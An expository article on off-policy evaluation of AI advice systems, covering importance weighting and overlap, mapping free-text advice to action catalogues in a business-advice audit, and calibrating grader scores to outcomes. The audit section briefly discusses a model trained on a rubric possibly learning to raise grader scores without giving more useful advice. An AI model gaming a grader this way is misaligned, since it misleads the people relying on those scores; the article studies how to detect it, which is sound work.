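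Even without such changes, the ESS predicts error only moderately well. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compared diagnostics with the actual error of weighted estimates in 540 simulated settings. The rank correlation with the error was −0.41 for the ESS, +0.42 for missing support and +0.35 for the largest weight. The extent of disagreement between the logging policy and the policy under evaluation mattered most. When they disagreed, the share of settings with a typical bias above 10% rose from 8% to 32%.

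There is no agreed minimum ESS. The stroke paper cites 10% of the records as a common rule, and Landesberg and Narayan suggest 30%, which the always-high policy just passes with 32%. But the percentage needed depends on the size of the log, since 1% of a million records is plenty for most purposes and even 30% of 100 records is not. It makes more sense to convert the ESS into a standard error and compare that with the smallest effect worth finding.

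### Small differences across a whole reply

The example had two kinds of advice. When the advice is instead a full reply, its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences in token probability between two models multiply. *OTROPE* (2026) gives this as one reason weights for language models degenerate.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence shows how fast this happens. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token means that the new model gives the tokens it writes a probability about 5% higher, on average, than the old model would. Few readers would notice a difference that small in a single sentence. Over a reply of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, the divergence adds up to

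$$200 \times 0.05 = 10 \text{ nats}, \qquad e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$$

A typical reply from the new model is then about 22,000 times as probable under the new model as under the old one. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) proves that, under fairly general conditions, accurate weighting needs a sample of about the exponential of the divergence, which here is about 22,000 records. The paper also shows that this requirement behaves like a cut-off on a logarithmic scale, so a sample well below it is nearly useless and one well above it is enough. The requirement is about 150 records at 100 tokens and nearly 500 million at 400 tokens.

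The ESS can be lower still. In a large log, it is about n/(1 + χ²), where χ² (chi-squared) is another measure of the distance between two policies. For true weights, 1 + χ² is the average squared weight, and *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) describes its connection with the ESS. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that 1 + χ² is at least the exponential of the divergence, and that the gap can be enormous. With a divergence of 10 nats, therefore, 22,000 records are worth at most about one ordinary record.

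Landesberg and Narayan checked this effect in a simulation where they knew every probability exactly. For moderate and large differences between the policies, lengthening the replies from 25 to 400 tokens raised the typical error of weighting from about 0.02 to about 0.5, while the error of a direct method stayed near 0.01. The outcome depended only on the first token, so an analyst who knew that could have weighted by that token alone. This is why weighting by a summary of the text is attractive.

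### Too many recorded causes

The same multiplication happens with the context when a person or an unrecorded rule chose the advice. The analyst then has to estimate the propensities. Recording more about each case helps rule out confounding but also makes the advice easier to predict. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, argue that researchers underestimate this conflict.

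Suppose half the cases in the records got detailed advice and half got brief advice. Suppose the records also contain many unrelated yes-or-no facts, each true of 60% of the cases with detailed advice and 40% of those with brief advice. With ten such facts, a typical case that received detailed advice had odds of about 2.3 to 1 of receiving it. With 100 facts, the odds are about 3,300 to 1, and almost no comparable cases received brief advice.

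D'Amour and colleagues show that if every propensity stays within fixed limits, such as 0.1 and 0.9, the average difference between the two groups across the recorded facts has an upper bound that shrinks as the number of facts grows. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that with very many facts the two groups must be almost balanced on average, which is a demanding requirement for data from ordinary practice. *Discrete Optimization for Interpretable Study Populations and Randomization Inference* (2014), a study of severe sepsis, considers a weaker requirement, that each patient lie within the range spanned by patients in the other group. This too is hard to meet with even a moderate number of facts.

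An analyst can mostly avoid this conflict if the log records the probability with which the model sampled each piece of advice. That probability already accounts for everything that influenced the advice, and the analyst can add further facts about the patient to the outcome model without changing the weights.

### The Arena benchmark

Landesberg and Narayan ran the most detailed test so far of weighting on ordinary chatbot text. They took 5,000 first messages in English from Chatbot Arena and kept the 4,961 for which they could compute all the probabilities they needed. Five systems answered every prompt:

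- the logging policy, the model Llama 3.3 70B with a standard instruction to be helpful;
- a copy of it, with only the random seed changed;
- the same model with a prompt telling it to imagine parallel universes and pick the reply that most improves the user's life;
- a larger model, Llama 3.1 405B;
- a system with instructions to confuse and mislead the user.

None of the systems used top-k or top-p truncation, so truncation caused no structural failure of overlap. The grader was a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and GPT-5's scores for every answer served as the "truth". GPT-5 and the grader used the same rating instructions, and the benchmark included no human outcomes. It therefore measures how well each method recovers a larger model's scores, not whether the answers helped anybody.

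The researchers tried 13 estimators on samples of different sizes. Self-normalised weighting, which used the raw weights, put only 38% of pairs of systems in the right order, against 50% for coin-tossing. For other estimators, they "stabilised" the weights by fitting two step functions of the grader's score to them, one rising and one falling, and using a mixture of the two instead. The mixture could also include a constant weight of 1, and they rescaled it to average 1. This raised the effective sample size (ESS) above 80% for every system, but the share of pairs in the right order was still only 47%. The 38% and 47% both come from repeated samples of the same ten pairs, so the gap between 38% and 50% may be peculiar to these systems.

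| System compared with the logging policy | ESS, raw weights | ESS, stabilised weights | Target-typicality coverage | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% | 1.9 |
| Parallel-universes prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% | 60.5 |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% | 23.8 |
| Misleading system | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% | 37.6 |

The copy's ESS was 26% instead of 100% because of errors in the recomputed probabilities, which need not be large. For a 200-token reply, independent errors of about 8% per token would be enough. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related problem, in which the software that trains a model and the software that samples from it assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Landesberg and Narayan add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not let customers compute the probability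 of a given reply from their chat models, so for many products nobody outside the provider could calculate these weights.

The stabilised weights show why a high ESS can mislead. If every weight were 1, the ESS would be 100%, but the estimate for every new system would be the old system's average. Stabilisation moves the weights towards 1. It cut the typical error from 0.160 to 0.025, but that figure leaves out the misleading system, and the others were similar in quality to the old system. Estimates that hardly differ from the old system's average would produce the small errors and near-random ranking seen here.

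### A floor on precision

Landesberg and Narayan's own explanation is a lower bound on the standard error of any weighted estimate. Let T be a set of prompts and replies that is typical of the target policy. Then

$$\text{SE} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_T}{\sqrt{n}} \times \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta}} \times \sqrt{1 + \chi^2_T}$$

The first factor is ordinary noise. Here n is the number of records, and σ_T is the smallest standard deviation of the outcome, within T, for a given prompt and reply.

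The second factor is the coverage penalty, where α is the share of the target policy's replies that fall in T and β is the same share for the logging policy. If the old assistant rarely writes the kind of reply the new one usually writes, β is small and the penalty is large.

The third is shape mismatch. Even inside T the two policies may favour different replies, and χ²_T measures how much they differ there.

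In the cough example, let T be all high-graded advice. The always-high policy gives only high-graded advice, so α = 1, and the log has β = 0.5. Within T, the policy has equal numbers of mild and severe cases, but the log has 20% mild and 80% severe, so 1 + χ²_T = 0.5²/0.2 + 0.5²/0.8 = 1.5625. The product of the squared second and third factors is 2 × 1.5625 = 3.125, and dividing 2,000 by 3.125 gives the same ESS of 640 as before. The outcome is least noisy in mild cases, where its standard deviation is 0.22, so no weighted estimate can have a standard error below 0.9 points.

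To apply the bound to text, the researchers defined T by how improbable each reply is under the new model, measured as the average negative log probability per token. T contains the replies that score below a cutoff, set so that 90% of the new model's own replies fall below it. Target-typicality coverage is the share of logged replies in T, and it is used to estimate β. It was between 19% and 49% for the three systems that differed from the logging policy. The identical copy should have scored 90% but scored 79.6%, presumably because of the same errors in the probabilities.

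They recommend against weighting when coverage is below 0.70, a threshold they chose so that about 5,000 records would be enough to detect a difference of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The threshold comes from this one benchmark, where no system's coverage fell between 0.49 and 0.80. Any threshold in that range would have sorted the four systems the same way, so a team with clinical or school data has no particular reason to adopt 0.70.

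Low coverage also seems to explain only a small part of the inflation. With α = 0.9, the coverage penalty is 1.3 at a coverage of 49% and 2.1 at 19%, while the paper's overall inflation factors are 24 to 61, so most of the inflation must come from shape mismatch. The parallel-universes prompt has the best coverage of the three but the worst inflation factor. One reason may be that T has no lower limit on surprise. A bland reply with very low surprise under the new model counts as typical even if the new model hardly ever writes it. Passing the threshold is therefore not enough to make weighting safe.

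The proof of the bound assumes true importance weights. Stabilised weights can go below the bound by accepting bias, so it is a better explanation for the failure of the raw weights than for that of the stabilised ones. Landesberg and Narayan say they cannot separate the effect of poor overlap from that of unreliable probabilities.

### Remedies and what they cost

**Changing the population.** An analyst can drop cases from the log where one kind of advice was almost certain. Suppose the log of 2,000 also had 1,000 critical cases, of which 980 got high-graded advice and 20 did not, and that high-graded advice raises recovery by 15 points in critical cases and 5 points in the rest. The average effect is 8.3 points, but estimating it relies on the 20 critical cases without high-graded advice, each with a weight of 50. Dropping all cases with a propensity outside 0.1 to 0.9 removes the critical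 cases and leaves a precise estimate of 5 points for the rest.

Overlap weights do this gradually. Li, Lock Morgan and Zaslavsky (2014), in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting*, weight each record by the probability that the case would have received the other advice. A critical case with high-graded advice gets a weight of 0.02, and one with low-graded advice gets 0.98. No weight can exceed 1, and Li and colleagues prove that these weights give the estimate the smallest large-sample variance in a broad class. With these weights, the estimate in the example is 5.6 points. It applies to cases that could realistically have received either kind of advice, and reflects critical cases very little, though the advice matters most there. Both methods suit the effect claim, if the analyst reports which cases count, but not the ranking and level claims, which concern everyone the new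 assistant would advise.

Overlap improves when the target policy stays close to the logging policy. A policy that only doubles the odds of giving high-graded advice has an effective sample size of about 1,850 out of 2,000, compared with 640 for a policy that always gives it. However, the predicted gain in recovery is also smaller, at 0.6 points instead of 2.5. A team can move in steps, deploying a small change and using the new log to judge the next one, but each step needs its own round of follow-up.

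*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) calculated weights from a summary of each reply (the tool the coach used and the reply's style) instead of its exact wording. At most 0.29% of the weights reached the cap of 50. This method assumes that replies with the same summary do equally well whichever system wrote them. If the new system's replies are better written than the old system's replies of the same kind, the estimate misses the improvement.

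When the log has no information about some advice, the analyst can still report a range for the overall recovery rate, because the recovery rate in the cases with unseen advice must lie between 0 and 100%. The assistant that recommends oxygen measurement in severe cases gets 47.5 percentage points from the mild half of the cases and between 0 and 50 from the severe half, so its overall recovery rate is between 47.5% and 97.5%. The width of the range equals the share of cases with unseen advice, so it would be 5 points if only 5% of cases were affected. Clinicians might estimate that between 40% and 65% of the severe cases would recover, which would narrow the range to 67.5–80%, but the result would then depend partly on their judgment.

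Landesberg and Narayan use the direct method with fresh replies by default. This method needs no overlap, but it relies on the grader's scores, so it cannot test the grader.

Landesberg and Narayan also estimate a tail index, which describes how quickly very large weights become rare. A value below 2 implies that the weights have infinite variance, and they advise against drawing conclusions from logs when it is below 1. The index was between 0.13 and 0.56 for the raw weights of all three systems that differed from the logging policy, so by their rule the logs could not be used to determine how good those systems were.

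A team in this position can change what it logs from now on. If the clinic's assistant recommends oxygen measurement in a random 20% of severe cases, about 200 of the next 1,000 severe cases will include that advice. That is enough to estimate their recovery rate with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

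## Reducing free text to actions, with an audit of business advice

Two assistants almost never write the same reply, but they often recommend the same action. For example, a business owner who follows either "Ring your three largest debtors this week" or "Prioritise collection of overdue invoices" will chase late payments. If an analyst sorts advice into a fixed list of actions, a log can contain many cases of an action even when the exact wording of the advice never appears in it. In August 2026, a team at the software company Intuit used this approach to audit business advice and compared the results with a grader's scores.

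### Overlap between actions instead of texts

Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, work out when reducing text to actions is sound. They calculate importance weights from a description of each action, such as its category, and show that overlap then has to hold only for the descriptions. If the new assistant recommends debt collection, the old one must have had some chance of recommending it too, but not necessarily in the same words. In their experiments, the variance of ordinary importance weighting rose more than 300-fold when the number of possible actions went from 10 to 5,000.

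Accounting data suggest that the gain can be large. *Observational Policy Ranking for SMB Financial Guidance from Multi-Action Accounting Logs* (Harsola, Subrahmaniam and colleagues, 2026) sorted the changes that 7,505 firms had made into 34 categories, such as cancelling subscriptions or switching payment processors. After weighting, the median effective sample size was 58% of the records with a given change and 93% of the records without it. In the Arena benchmark, which weighted whole replies, the effective sample size was less than 1% for every system that differed from the logging policy. The two tasks are very different, but a weight based on a category avoids the long product of token probabilities that made the Arena weights so uneven.

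Someone still has to choose the list of actions. Broad actions give good overlap but group advice that works differently, while narrow ones bring the overlap problem back. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) notes that good descriptions of actions are hard to define by hand, and learns them from the log with a model that predicts outcomes. *How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) recommends developing the sorting rule on one part of the data and estimating effects on another. Text can be sorted in so many plausible ways that an analyst who keeps adjusting the categories after seeing the effects will probably find a pattern in noise.

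### Versions of the same action

Sorting relies on the same kind of assumption as the health-coaching study's summaries of replies. Write Y(a,k) for the outcome if someone takes action a in version k. For the wording and details to be safe to ignore, every version must have the same effect:

$$Y(a,k) = Y(a,k') \quad \text{for all versions } k \text{ and } k' \text{ of action } a$$

VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, discuss surgery, where each surgeon is in effect a different version of the treatment. If surgeons differ in skill, the condition fails, but the average effect of surgery can still be useful to a patient who cannot choose the surgeon. That average is taken over the versions people actually received. According to *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019), it can then be interpreted causally only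 where the mix of versions is the same as in the sample.

A new assistant may well change the mix. Suppose that raising the price of one popular product adds 6 percentage points to a firm's profit growth, and raising all prices at once takes away 2. Of the firms in the log that raised prices, 75% did it for one product, so the average effect of "raise prices" is

$$0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times (-2) = 4 \text{ points}$$

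An assistant that always recommends raising all prices gets credit for +4 when the true effect of its advice is −2. The 6-point error is the difference in the mix (75%) times the difference in effect (8 points). Saito and Joachims prove a similar result for weighting, where the bias grows with the difference in effect between actions in the same category and with how differently the two policies choose among them.

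Small details can matter a great deal. In a 2018 preprint of their paper, Egami and colleagues imagine sorting candidates' biographies by whether they mention military service. Two biographies could both mention it, with only one adding that the candidate was dishonourably discharged.

*Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) notes that versions of an action can also introduce confounding. If well-run firms raise prices selectively and badly run ones raise them across the board, part of the difference in outcomes between the two versions comes from differences between the firms. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) deals with hidden versions by reporting a range for the effect instead of a single figure.

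### How the audit worked

Ben Shoham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, to read a firm's financial records and recommend one step to increase its gross profit. For each set of records, the model wrote 12 recommendations, a grader scored them, and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The grader was Claude Opus 4.5 with a rubric of eleven yes-or-no criteria. One is a safety gate that gives zero to any recommendation that would significantly harm the business. The other ten count equally, and seven of them are mainly about the write-up. The recommendation should cite a figure from the records, name a specific vendor, account or item, and state only facts from the records. It should also identify a pattern that isn't obvious, acknowledge the main risk, put a number on the expected impact, and base that number on the records. The remaining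 three are closer to the action. They cover whether the firm can carry it out at once, whether the expected impact is in the right direction, and whether the target is large enough to matter for gross profit.

A model trained this way may learn to get higher scores from the grader without giving more useful advice. To check, the team used logged records of what firms had done and how their gross profit had grown from the year before.

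In the first stage, they estimated the effect of each action by comparing firms that took it with firms that took a different action from the catalogue. Neural networks used a numerical summary of each firm's records to predict its growth with the action, its growth without it, and its propensity to take the action. The team combined these predictions with the recorded growth to calculate φ, the doubly robust effect estimate, for each logged case.

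The catalogue had 60 actions, of which 49 were eligible. For each of these, the team divided the logged cases into ten bins by propensity and averaged φ within each bin. If C(a,b) is the set of cases in bin b for action a, the entry in the table is

$$\hat\tau(a,b) = \frac{1}{|C(a,b)|}\sum_{i \in C(a,b)} \phi_i$$

The table could have up to 490 entries, but the team removed those with too few records or too small an effective sample size.

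The second stage is a lookup. Nobody had acted on the new recommendations, so they had no outcomes of their own. A separate language model, the mapper, assigned each one to an action in the catalogue or marked it "no match". The propensity model then placed the firm in a bin for that action, and the recommendation received the value in the table. For example, "move your card payments to a cheaper provider" might map to switching payment processors. If the firm is in the third bin and the entry there is 0.03, the recommendation counts as 0.03. A system's estimated lift is the average over its M scored recommendations:

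$$\widehat{\text{lift}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\hat\tau(a_j,b_j)$$

The team did this for 500 held-out business states in each of five runs.

### What the rubric and the audit found

The rubric scores are the average number of the ten quality criteria met, with unsafe advice counted as zero.

| System | Rubric score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained on the rubric | 9.514 | 9.505 to 9.524 |
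| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.365 | 9.354 to 9.376 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.982 | 8.954 to 9.010 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.949 | 8.911 to 8.988 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.712 | 8.644 to 8.780 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.457 | 8.384 to 8.531 |

The audit ranked the systems in a different order. The downside rate is the share of recommendations with a negative estimated effect, and the last column shows the average effect of the worst tenth.

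| System | Estimated lift | Downside rate | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, trained on the rubric | 0.0228 ± 0.0017 | 15.5% | −0.073 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 0.0170 ± 0.0024 | 19.4% | −0.094 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0104 ± 0.0031 | 23.2% | −0.100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0082 ± 0.0056 | 32.7% | −0.124 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0028 ± 0.0028 | 32.0% | −0.114 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.0025 ± 0.0018 | 36.2% | −0.116 |

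A lift of 0.0228 means about 2.3 percentage points more growth than after some other action in the catalogue. The trained model ranks first in both tables. The untrained model ranks last on the rubric but second on lift. Claude Opus 4.5, which served as grader, ranks third on the rubric and last on lift.

These tables allow a rough test of the ranking claim. If d is the difference between a system's two ranks, the rank correlation is

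$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 26}{6 \times 35} \approx 0.26$$

The correlation would be 1 if the two orders matched and −1 if one were the reverse of the other. The trained model's training used this rubric. Without that model, the correlation is −0.30 over the other five systems. Without the untrained model as well, it is +0.40 over the four commercial systems.

The correlation changes sign when one system is left out, so it is weak evidence. If scores and lifts were unrelated, six systems would still show a correlation of at least 0.26 about one time in three. To pass a conventional 5% test, six systems would need a correlation of about 0.89 in either direction, and five would need a perfect match or a perfect reversal. The audit therefore doesn't show whether the rubric ranks systems well or badly.

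In the comparison of the two Qwen models, which bears on the selection claim, training on the rubric raised the rubric score by about 1.06 points and the estimated lift by 34%, from 0.0170 to 0.0228. That difference of 0.0058 in estimated lift is the paper's best evidence that optimising for this grader helped.

### Problems with the estimated lift

The intervals in the audit are too narrow for that comparison. They describe how much the average changed between five runs, which differed in the sampled businesses and the wording of the advice. All five runs used the same table of effects, so they share any error in it. The error doesn't cancel when two systems are compared, because they recommend different actions. Suppose 40% of one system's advice recommends a certain action, compared with 10% of another's, and the estimated effect of that action has a standard error of 0.03. This alone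 gives the difference between the systems a standard error of 0.30 × 0.03 = 0.009, which is more than 0.0058 and would not shrink with more runs.

Such concentration is realistic. When Harsola and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to pick from their 34 categories to raise gross profit, it chose the same one in 39.5% of cases. Proper intervals might be about as wide as the ones they got by resampling whole firms, which were about ±0.03 for a system's gross-profit score and ±0.02 for the difference between two systems. Their scoring formula is different, so the figures do not carry over exactly, but with a margin of ±0.02, even the trained model's lead of 0.0124 over Claude Opus 4.6 would be inconclusive.

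The same study included two simple baselines that would be useful in any audit of this kind. Recommending the most common change to every firm scored 0.038, and picking changes at random, in proportion to how common they were, scored 0.022, though that interval included zero. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.031. A positive score therefore does not show that a system fitted its advice to the particular firm. The lookup in Ben Shoham and colleagues' audit also makes this hard to show, because it distinguishes firms only by their propensity bin. Two firms in the same bin get the same value for the same action, even if it suits one of them much better.

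The audit also drops advice that matches no action. If 10% of the trained model's recommendations were unmatched and had an average effect of −0.10, its overall lift would be 0.9 × 0.0228 − 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.0105, the same as the published figure for Claude Opus 4.6. An effect that bad is plausible, since the worst tenth of Claude Opus 4.6's matched advice averages −0.10. Readers need each system's match rate to judge how much the dropped advice matters.

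Hidden causes are probably the largest problem. Firms chose their own actions, often for reasons that the accounts don't contain. An owner who has just been promised a large order may open a new sales channel, but the firm would have grown anyway. If such private good news is 20 percentage points more common among firms that take a certain action, and adds 12 points to growth, it creates an apparent effect of 0.024, slightly more than the trained model's whole lift. A system that favours expansion would then look better than one that favours caution. Harsola and colleagues also found that firms often make several changes in the same month, so the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of another. A sensitivity analysis would show how strong a hidden cause would have to be to overturn the result.

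### Actions taken and advice given

The table contains the effects of actions that firms took, but an assistant only gives advice. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom got access to a business assistant based on GPT-4. The published version found no detectable average effect on revenues and profits. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. The two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, and the difference seems to have come from which advice they implemented. An audit that assumes every owner carries out the recommended action would miss this difference.

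Uptake may also depend on how well the assistant explains its advice, but the mapping discards the explanation. Suppose owners follow 30% of the untrained model's recommendations and 60% of Claude Opus 4.6's better-written ones, and that ignored advice has no effect. The lift per recommendation offered is then 0.3 × 0.0170 = 0.0051 for the untrained model and 0.6 × 0.0104 = 0.0062 for Claude Opus 4.6, which reverses their order. The mapping also discards details that distinguish versions of the same action, such as the named vendor and the exact amount. The audit cannot credit these details as the rubric does, even where they would make the action work better.

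Ben Shoham and colleagues argue that the rubric and the audit should be read together. They say the rubric rewards well-formed advice while the audit rewards advice that points to actions with a good record, so a system can do well on one and badly on the other. They put most weight on the trained model because it ranks first on both, which they say makes it less likely that the model merely adapted to the grader. They present the audit as a way to rank systems, not as a measure of the real impact of deployed advice. The limits they list are the observational data, the dropped recommendations, the restriction to one action at a time, and the focus on gross profit.

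They also argue that because the two rankings disagree, the audit is not a copy of the rubric. That is right, but an audit that was mostly noise would disagree with the rubric too. To check for noise, one can split the logged firms in half, build a separate table of effects from each half, and see whether both tables rank the systems in the same order. If they do, chance is an unlikely explanation for the ranking, though confounding could still produce the same wrong order in both halves.

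A better test of the grader would use individual recommendations instead of six averages. The grader would score the same recommendations that the mapper sorts, and the analyst would check whether, of two recommendations for the same firm, the one with the higher score tends to map to the action with the larger estimated effect. With 500 firms and six systems, there are up to 7,500 such pairs in each run. They are far from independent because they all rely on one table of effects, so the analyst should resample the logged firms and rebuild the table each time to get an interval that reflects the uncertainty in the table.

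## Calibrating scores to outcomes and checking the calibration on a new system

The audit of business advice compared scores with outcomes. A team can also use scores to predict outcomes, by learning from old records what outcome to expect at each score and then applying that rule to a new system's scores. This gives a forecast, such as a recovery rate. The forecast depends on the level claim that the rule is still right on average for the new system's advice, a property known as transport.

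### The surrogate index

Economists developed this approach for programmes whose results take years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, which began as a 2019 working paper, combine two sets of data. The older set has short-term measures S, background facts X and the long-term outcome Y, but doesn't record who had the treatment. The newer set comes from an experiment and has the treatment, S and X, but no long-term outcome yet. The surrogate index is the expected outcome in the older data:

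$$\mu(s,x) = E_{\text{old}}[Y \mid S = s, X = x]$$

The researcher calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the treated with the untreated. To test the method, Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results of a job-training experiment in Riverside, California, and estimated the index with data from three other places. With six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare, they came close to the true effect on employment over nine years, and their standard error was 35% smaller than that of the estimate made directly from the long-term results.

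For a grader, S is the score, the older data are logged advice with known outcomes, and the treatment is the new system. The method makes three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: no hidden cause of the outcome affects which cases get the new system. A developer can ensure this by having both systems answer the same prompts.
- Surrogacy: once the score and context are known, the identity of the system doesn't improve the forecast. This is Prentice's condition with the context added.
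- Comparability: a given score and context lead to the same average outcome in both sets of data, and the older set covers every combination that occurs in the newer one.

Athey and colleagues prove that data of this kind cannot contradict the three assumptions taken together, because no record contains both the new treatment and the outcome. In their online advertising example, clicks predict purchases in older data from informative advertisements, but a clickbait advertisement raises clicks and sells nothing. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the website, reduces the error. A team could likewise use several rubric scores instead of one total.

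*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that hidden causes can bias the index even when the short-term measures carry the treatment's whole effect. Suppose a grader gives 8 to replies about mild cases and 4 to replies about severe ones, 90% of the mild cases and 50% of the severe ones recover, and the advice makes no difference. A line fitted to the scores alone predicts 50% recovery at a score of 4 and 90% at a score of 8. If a new assistant's replies about severe cases score 6 because the layout is better, the line predicts 70% recovery for those cases, but 50% will still recover. If severity was logged, including it in X removes this error. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) develops a version of the method for unrecorded causes.

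The surest way to check a calibration is to wait for the real outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index built from early data with revenue after 18 months. Once the index included more than the first month of data, its estimates of the treatment effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy that simply maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice.

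### Fitting and correcting the curve

Suppose the clinic has 2,000 scored replies from its current assistant but can phone only 200 families, whom it picks at random. The table shows how many children had recovered, with the families split into halves for later use.

| Score | First half recovered | Second half recovered | All 200 | Fitted rate | Replies in the full log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
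| 5 | 16 of 25 | 8 of 15 | 24 of 40 (60%) | 60% | 500 |
| 6 | 21 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 45 of 60 (75%) | 72.5% | 600 |
| 7 | 19 of 25 | 23 of 35 | 42 of 60 (70%) | 72.5% | 500 |
| 8 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 34 of 40 (85%) | 85% | 400 |

Landesberg and Narayan fit the curve by isotonic regression, which finds the closest fit that never falls as the score rises. Recovery drops from 75% to 70% between scores of 6 and 7, so the method pools the two groups and assigns both their joint rate, 87 of 120. The curve predicts 145 recoveries among the 200 children, the same number as recorded. It stays flat below the lowest score and above the highest, so it doesn't extend a trend beyond the data. The method assumes that recovery never falls as the score rises, so if a grader ranks advice backwards, the best curve it can fit is a flat line.

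Many graders favour long answers, so a long reply that scores 8 may deserve a lower forecast than a short reply with the same score. To account for this, Landesberg and Narayan first fit a smooth prediction of the outcome from score and length, then rank the replies by that prediction and fit the isotonic curve to the ranks. The first prediction could also use severity, but not a blood oxygen reading from the following day, because that reading doesn't exist when a new reply needs a forecast.

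Averaging the fitted rates over all 2,000 replies gives 71.9%. The curve has partly adapted to chance features of the 200 cases, so Landesberg and Narayan add a correction:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat f(S_i) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in L}\left(Y_i - \hat f^{(-i)}(S_i)\right)$$

Here n is the number of scored replies, L is the set of m replies with known outcomes, and f̂⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is a curve fitted without case i or the cases grouped with it. The differences in the second sum are held-out residuals. When the cases are split into two halves, a curve fitted to the second half predicts 70.1 recoveries in the first, where there were 73. A curve fitted to the first half predicts 74.2 in the second, where there were 72. The residuals add up to 0.7 over 200 cases, an average of 0.35 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 72.2%.

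To get an interval, the analyst resamples the data, refits the curve, recomputes the correction and repeats this many times (Landesberg and Narayan use 2,000 rounds). The resampling has to keep together all records that share a prompt and, in a clinic, all records that share a clinician.

In this example, the scores explain only about 3% of the variation in recovery, so they barely improve the estimate. The corrected estimate has a standard error of 3.1 points, compared with 3.2 for the plain average of the 200 phone calls. A calibrated grader reduces the follow-up needed only to the extent that its scores predict the outcome, and recovery from a cough depends on much more than how the advice is worded.

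### Results on the Arena benchmark

The Arena benchmark used GPT-5's ratings in place of outcomes, and these ratings are easier to predict from a smaller model's scores than recovery would be. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true average rating for the systems other than the deliberately unhelpful one.

| Method | Intervals containing the true average |
|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0% |
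| Calibrated scores, treating the curve as exact | 15–52% |
| Calibrated scores, allowing for error in the curve by leaving out one part of the data at a time | 70–89% |
| Calibrated and corrected, with the whole fit bootstrapped | 93–99% |

The 0% makes the raw scores look worse than they are, because they still put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the right order. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) reanalysed a public sample of the data with 480 rated answers from the logging policy. The grader's average score was 0.84 and GPT-5's was 0.75, and 61% of the grader's scores were exactly 0.85. A narrow interval around 0.84 cannot contain 0.75, however well the grader orders the answers.

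Calibration therefore improved the levels much more than the ranking. It cut the typical error from 0.083 to about 0.022, but raised the share of correctly ordered pairs only to 91.8%. Adding length as a covariate raised that share to 94.4% but also raised the typical error slightly, to 0.026. At the largest sample size, with GPT-5 ratings for 5% of the prompts, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly at about a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 rate everything. For a single system, the cost would be about a ninth, because GPT-5 rates so few of the answers. The rest of the saving comes from reusing one curve, fitted to about 250 answers from the logging policy, for all five systems. The cost figure excludes the extra ratings needed to check whether that reuse was justified, which Landesberg and Narayan put at 10–20% initially.

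Sood concludes that the grader is better at comparing answers than at measuring the quality of a single answer, and proposes calibrating the chance that one system's answer beats another's. The evidence is thin for the comparisons that matter, which are those that don't involve the unhelpful system. Of 49 pairs of answers to the same prompts, the grader scored 23 as ties. It got all 18 of the untied pairs involving the unhelpful system right, but only four of the other eight. The proposal also needs a reference judgment of both answers, which a clinic's outcomes cannot supply.

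### Testing transport

Let f be the calibration fitted to the old system's records. Its error for a new system π′ is exactly the average residual under that system:

$$V(\pi') - E_{\pi'}[f(S,X)] = E_{\pi'}[Y - f(S,X)]$$

The transport test checks whether the right-hand side is zero. The analyst collects outcomes for a random sample of cases that the new system advised, subtracts the predicted outcome from each, and tests whether the mean difference is zero. If it isn't, Landesberg and Narayan advise refitting the curve with the new system's outcomes or declining to report a level. A mean difference of zero is a weaker condition than surrogacy, since it concerns only the average.

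On the Arena benchmark, three systems passed the calibration check and the unhelpful one failed. Its mean residual was −0.31, meaning the curve rated its answers far higher than GPT-5 did, though the system still ranked last. One likely reason for the error is that the logging policy rarely wrote very bad answers, and the curve's flat end gave every score below its range the same forecast.

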